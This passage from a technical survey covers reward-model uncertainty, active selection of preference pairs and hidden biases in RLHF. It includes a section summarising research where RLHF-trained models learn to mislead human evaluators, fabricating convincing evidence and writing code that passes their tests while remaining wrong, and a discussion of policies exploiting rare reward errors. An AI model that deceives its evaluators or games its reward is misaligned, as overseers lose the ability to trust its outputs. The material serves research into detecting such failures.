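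The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, Infomax and double Thompson sampling were clearly worse than random choice for DPO. The fourth and fifth rules, which the paper introduces, are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules produced better policies than training on 60,000 chosen at random or by the older uncertainty-based rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the complete original dataset.

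Comparisons between evenly matched answers have the highest Fisher information, but they can be less useful for DPO because it also trains on the answers themselves, making one more likely and the other less likely. A strong answer paired with a weak one provides a clear training signal, while two equally strong answers provide mostly noise. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling identified strong answers but paired them with others that were almost as good.

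The DPO results don't show that the uncertainty estimates caused the gain. The best average policy came from always pairing a large Qwen model with a small one and assuming that the large model's answer is better, which requires no reward estimates or labels. Measuring how much the uncertainty estimates add would require comparison with a rule that simply pairs the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, and none of the nine rules tested does this. The fixed Qwen pair did much worse for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO, so a varied set of answers still has advantages.

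The savings are also in labels, not computation. Choosing 10,000 pairs this way means generating 300,000 answers first.

### Labelling the current policy's answers

A policy's answers change as it trains, so comparisons of its old answers gradually become less relevant. Repeated rounds address this by labelling answers from the current policy, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four procedures on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with up to 200,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt.

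The offline procedure labelled only the starting policy's answers. The periodic procedure collected 25,600 comparisons at a time, then retrained the reward model and policy from their starting weights on all the data so far. The online procedure updated both models after every 64 comparisons. The fourth procedure added infomax to the online one, sampling 16 answers from the current policy and choosing the pair whose win probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

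For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair could at best show which wording people prefer.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth procedure matched the offline procedure with 200,000. Part of that reduction in labels came from online training, which did much better than the offline procedure even without infomax. But during online training, the policy's win rate suddenly collapsed after a certain number of batches. The policy update normally makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to p − ½, where p is the answer's estimated chance of beating the other answer. Adding a small positive constant to p − ½ in every update prevented the collapse.

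Infomax fell behind in the 2024 experiment but succeeded here, probably because the candidates came from a different source. In 2024 they came from Gemini Nano, which never changed, so its 100 answers always included many poor ones. Here they came from a steadily improving policy, so even a rule that selects for uncertainty everywhere mostly compared good answers.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied both the labels and the final win rates, so these results share the limitations of other gold-model experiments. Using human raters would also be difficult in practice, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes over 300 rounds, and the raters would have to finish each batch before the next update.

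### One term with either sign

The selection rules above need an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, instead build optimism or pessimism into the reward estimate itself. Let ℓ(r) be the total negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. Let J\*(r) be the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. The method minimises

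online: ℓ(r) − α J\*(r)

offline: ℓ(r) + α J\*(r),

where α sets the strength of the bias. When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the online version favours one that promises a good policy and the offline version favours one that doesn't. Since adding a constant to r would raise J\* without changing the fit, the method requires the reward to average zero over the answers of a fixed calibration policy.

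For example, suppose the reference policy gives a familiar answer and a new one equally often. The calibration policy always gives the familiar answer, so that answer's reward is 0. The new answer's reward is either 1 or −1, and nobody has compared the two answers yet. With β = 0.5, the online version assumes 1 and gives the new answer 88% of the time, while the offline version assumes −1 and gives it 12% of the time. If the new answer is bad, the optimism is temporary. J\* differs by 1 between the two possible rewards, and each win for the familiar answer shifts the log-likelihood by 1 in favour of −1. The online version therefore switches to −1 once the familiar answer leads by more than α wins.

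As with DPO, the reward function drops out of the calculation. The loss becomes the total DPO loss plus or minus

αβ E[log π(y′ | x)],

where y′ comes from the calibration policy. The minus sign is for offline use, and gives the same kind of supervised term as the RPO method described earlier, which imitates the baseline's answers. Online, the plus sign pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's answers and towards others.

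For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall over T online rounds shrinks like 1/√T. Their bound also contains a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the length of the weight vector. At C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard methods with explicit confidence bounds achieve the same 1/√T rate. The earlier result on greedy sampling suggests that a KL-penalised policy may explore enough without any bonus.

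The bonus may not encourage optimistic exploration. It contains no direct measure of how often people have compared an answer, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses of this kind can fail to encourage it when the policy has a KL penalty.

Experiments with the online bonus gave mixed results. Cen and colleagues first trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, while another PaLM 2 model labelled its answers during training. With the bonus, the win rate fluctuated more than with online DPO, which used the same kind of labels, but it ended higher. The model trained with the bonus also beat the online DPO model in a direct comparison, and it did better at the larger of the two values of α tested.

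In a second experiment, adding the bonus to repeated rounds of training made almost no difference. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for three rounds, with another model supplying labels between rounds, and compared it with published results for three rounds of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.15% with the bonus and 22.19% without it. A single round of ordinary DPO had reached 15.41%, so nearly all the improvement came from the extra rounds and their new data. The offline term had a clearer effect on multiple-choice science questions, where DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps while the pessimistic version's accuracy stayed steady.

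### What a tenfold saving is worth

If returns to data are roughly logarithmic, even a modestly better policy can count as a large saving in labels. Under the ceilings that Aouad and colleagues derive, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain in true reward by only 20%. A method that improved the policy's gain by 20% could therefore be reported as a tenfold saving in labels. That saving is worth having when the labels come from doctors or lawyers, but the policy's gain is still only 20% larger.

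In this model, choosing comparisons carefully can't raise the best achievable answer quality. Each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so past comparisons don't help to decide which untested answer to try. Gains from exploration have to come from features that answers share, and from policies that learn to write better answers for people to compare.

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. This thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. They fitted each procedure's win rate with the curve

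1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants, and extended the offline curve to 5,000 times its largest dataset. The formula assumes that every procedure eventually wins all its comparisons with the starting policy. If either procedure levels off first, as all of them did in the 2024 experiment, the projected saving could be far too small or far too large. The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels doesn't depend on this curve.

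### Asking a stronger model

During policy training, a developer can also send uncertain pairs to a stronger model instead of to people. Xu and colleagues do this with an algorithm that samples K answers to each prompt and calculates the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_(j≠i) (r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ).

The sum uses only reward differences, so the method can treat each pair of answers separately. If the small reward model's uncertainty about a pair is below a threshold, the method adds that model's estimated difference to the sum. Otherwise a reasoning model judges which answer is better, or declares a tie, and the method converts the verdict into a difference. Eight answers to a prompt make 28 pairs, so if 9% exceed the threshold, the reasoning model compares only two or three.

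The threshold applies only to epistemic uncertainty. A stronger model may well judge unfamiliar answers more accurately, but even an excellent judge can't tell which of two answers people prefer if they are evenly split. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs subtle differences in content with misleading differences in style, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Policies also improved more when the judge received the uncertain pairs than when it received the same number of random pairs.

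*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a small judge model should have calibrated uncertainty about what the most reliable available source of oversight would decide, so that it can identify the cases where it needs help. The paper adds that training on the target distribution with a suitable loss provides this calibration, but that judges built from general-purpose language models often lack it.

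Referring a pair to a judge corrects that pair's score but leaves the reward model as uncertain as before. Adding the judge's verdicts to the model's training data would reduce that uncertainty, but the model would then learn the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

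## Which reward errors do uncertainty estimates miss?

Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5, but labellers give the long answer an extra 0.8 for its length. Their choices then follow a gap of 0.3 in favour of the long answer, and they pick it 57% of the time. The table shows the typical 95% interval for the gap (long minus short), whose true value is −0.5:

| Comparisons | Typical interval | Chance that it contains the truth |
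|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.59 to 1.19 | 58% |
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0% |

More comparisons make the interval narrower and less likely to contain the true gap. At β = 0.1, a policy optimised on the estimated gap of 0.3 would favour the long answer by 20 to 1, while a policy optimised on the true reward would favour the short answer by about 150 to 1.

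In general, let r_∞ be the reward function that unlimited comparisons of the same kind would produce. The error is then

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r_∞) + (r_∞ − r).

The statistical error in a reward model typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but the bias does not depend on n. For two closely matched answers, the squared statistical error averages about 4/n, so beyond 400 comparisons even a bias of 0.1 is larger than the typical statistical error.

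Ensembles, Laplace variances and confidence intervals estimate only the first difference, and sometimes only part of it. Conformal intervals have a similar limitation because they cover the ratings people would give, whether or not those ratings are right. Bias also depends on how the developer collects the data, since giving labellers more time or hiring different ones would change r_∞.

### Credit for length

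Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Annotators | Users' upvotes | Prompts for better and worse answers |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
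| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers by length into 20-token bins and measuring how much PPO raised the score within each bin. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bins.

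They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer was to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time.

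It's hard to tell how much of this error comes from labeller bias. Longer answers often contain more information, and the WebGPT annotators, who compared answers directly, favoured longer ones only slightly, but the reward model exaggerated that preference. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Part of the error therefore seems to come from the models relying on length because it is easy to learn, which better data could correct.

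They tested this by removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, the correlation with length fell to −0.09, and the new policy beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time with answers averaging 148 tokens. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on the balanced data was 52.6% accurate, close to chance, and on RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62.

### Answers that mislead the labellers

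Optimisation can also make answers harder for people to judge accurately. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

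| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judgements on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

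Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

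When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the policy's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem. The source of the flaws is less clear. The two reward models for the reading task could have learned the weaknesses in people's judgement, or could have made their own errors that happened to favour persuasive answers. The programming reward was a stand-in for how students check code, not a fitted model.

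Extra labels can make this kind of error worse. If each evaluator were independently wrong 58.5% of the time on every question, a majority of three would be wrong 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 96% of the time. Real error rates vary between questions, but on any question that most evaluators get wrong, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

### One reward for different people

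A reward model can be biased even if every labeller knows exactly what they want. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's income or the instructions they received.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students, is a nuisance to well-off students and very valuable to poorer ones. Suppose 80% of labellers are well off and lose 1 unit of reward from reading it, while the other 20% gain 5. The average gain is 0.2, so the chatbot should include the information.

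Even if every labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, 59% of the labels will favour leaving the information out. A gain of 5 already wins 99% of a poorer student's votes, so a larger gain would barely change the result. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 0.35 in favour of leaving the information out, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.39. This estimate is accurate for the pooled votes, but it has the wrong sign for the average benefit, and the interval contains neither group's true gap. A narrow interval for the pooled votes therefore doesn't show that the estimate is right for the person asking.

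In the theory of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each labeller always chooses the answer they prefer, so a label contains no information about the strength of the preference. They prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited random pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each answer beats the others. For a given prompt, and ignoring a small regularisation term, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

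Σ_y′ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ_y′ P(y preferred to y′)

for every answer y. The left side rises with r̂(y), so answers that win more votes overall get higher rewards. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers people compared.

No method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such labels, because a student whose gain would be 5 casts the same vote as one whose gain would be 0.5. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Liu and colleagues calculate intervals for raters of differing reliability, but these don't solve the problem because Liu and colleagues still assume one true reward for everyone.

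### Rare but enormous errors

Even an accurate standard deviation can be a poor guide to a policy's risk if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

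The policy only needs to move a little probability to answers that score above a very high threshold. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, for t of at least 1:

| Threshold | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same rise would require a divergence of 150 nats. The policy has hardly changed for other answers, and a light-tailed true reward can't change much at such a small divergence. The estimated reward therefore rises by 15 with almost no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". Ordinary calibration tests would miss the danger, because a sample of 1,000 held-out answers has a one-in-a-million chance of including a score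 above 1,000.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is essential to that result. As the example with unfamiliar answers showed, normal errors can also do harm when worse answers have noisier scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when wrong answers start to win in best-of-N. If correct answers have the higher mean score μ_c and wrong ones the larger standard deviation s_w, their top scores are about equal at

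N ≈ exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²) ].

With a difference of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1.4 and 1, this gives N ≈ 23.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had mostly light-tailed scores. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, scored highly. The best scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

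If future reward models do have heavy tails, a different penalty could help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π). Between the two policies in the table, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats while the KL divergence falls. The paper's experiments used artificial heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the reward, so they don't show how common such tails are in ordinary training.

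### Can hidden errors become visible?

Developers can expose some of the errors that uncertainty estimates miss by making reward models less alike, modelling disagreement between people, or collecting fresh labels. The evidence supports each method for certain kinds of error.

Varying the reward models' pretraining exposes errors that come from one network's features, but Eisenstein and colleagues' policies still overused lists. If the labels favour long or persuasive answers, every reward model that fits them well will learn that preference. More generally, Hahami and colleagues note that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the reward distribution it is computed from.

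Modelling disagreement works better when labels depend on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of rewards to each answer, using data in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model's input did not include which instruction applied to which pair. With a normal distribution for each answer, the answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The lower share for the combined data correctly indicates that the two sets of labels conflict.

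The distributions were also useful for scoring. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. With the better of two distributional models, scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The test favoured this method because the conflicting labels came from two clearly different instructions. If everyone makes the same mistake, the labels agree and the distribution does not reveal the error.

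Fresh labels can correct errors on new kinds of answers if the labellers judge those answers correctly. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people often misjudged the answers, and fresh approvals from the same evaluators would have confirmed the false improvement. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, didn't help either. The one Wen and colleagues adapted worked well on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own programming model. Correcting this kind of error takes better judgements, such as those of experts without a time limit, or a program that checks the answer.

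### Tests that separate bias from statistical error

A developer can estimate both parts of the error with two reward models and a set of trusted votes. The procedure is to fit the models to separate halves of the comparisons, with no labeller in both halves, and then choose test pairs from the optimised policy's answers. Two experts independently vote on each pair. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' predicted chances that the first answer wins, and let v₁ and v₂ be 1 if the corresponding expert prefers it and 0 otherwise. Then

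squared bias ≈ average of (p₁ − v₁)(p₂ − v₂)

statistical variance ≈ ½ · average of (p₁ − p₂)².

Independent errors from the models or the experts average out of the product, but an error that both models share remains. In the opening example, with 100 comparisons in each half, the product would average about 0.039 and the statistical variance would be about 0.002. With 1,000 such pairs, the average product would have a standard error of about 0.009, so the test could detect the bias with 2,000 expert votes. This assumes that the experts have no shared bias.

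Two models that start from the same pretrained network may also share errors that more data would remove. Repeating the test with more training comparisons separates these errors from lasting bias. If the product keeps falling as the number of comparisons grows, more data are helping. If it levels off above zero, removing the remaining bias will require different labels or a different model.

Other measurements can locate the source of the bias:

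- To test for length bias, compare scores within narrow ranges of length, as Singhal and colleagues did, or ask experts to judge answers edited to differ only in padding.
- To test whether the policy misleads labellers, measure approval and correctness before and after training. A rise in approval alone is the pattern that Wen and colleagues found.
- To distinguish differences between people from random choices, show the same pair to the same labellers twice. If the votes split evenly because everyone is indifferent, people will repeat their own choice about half the time. If two groups have firm and opposite preferences, they will nearly always repeat it.

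The most direct test for best-of-N is to check the highest-scoring answers. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers with average correctness. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top answers were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of the failing reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same size as the one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

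The shape of the score distribution was a poor substitute for checking correctness. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) needs no labels because it estimates the tail of that distribution from the sampled scores alone. But when Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on N would help, it did no better than chance. Correctness among the top answers and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted this very well. In the six bad combinations, choosing N from half the data raised correctness on the other half by about 9 percentage points compared with best-of-32.

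Such an audit applies only up to the number of answers it samples, N. An error confined to the top 0.01% of answers can change average correctness by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 10,000.
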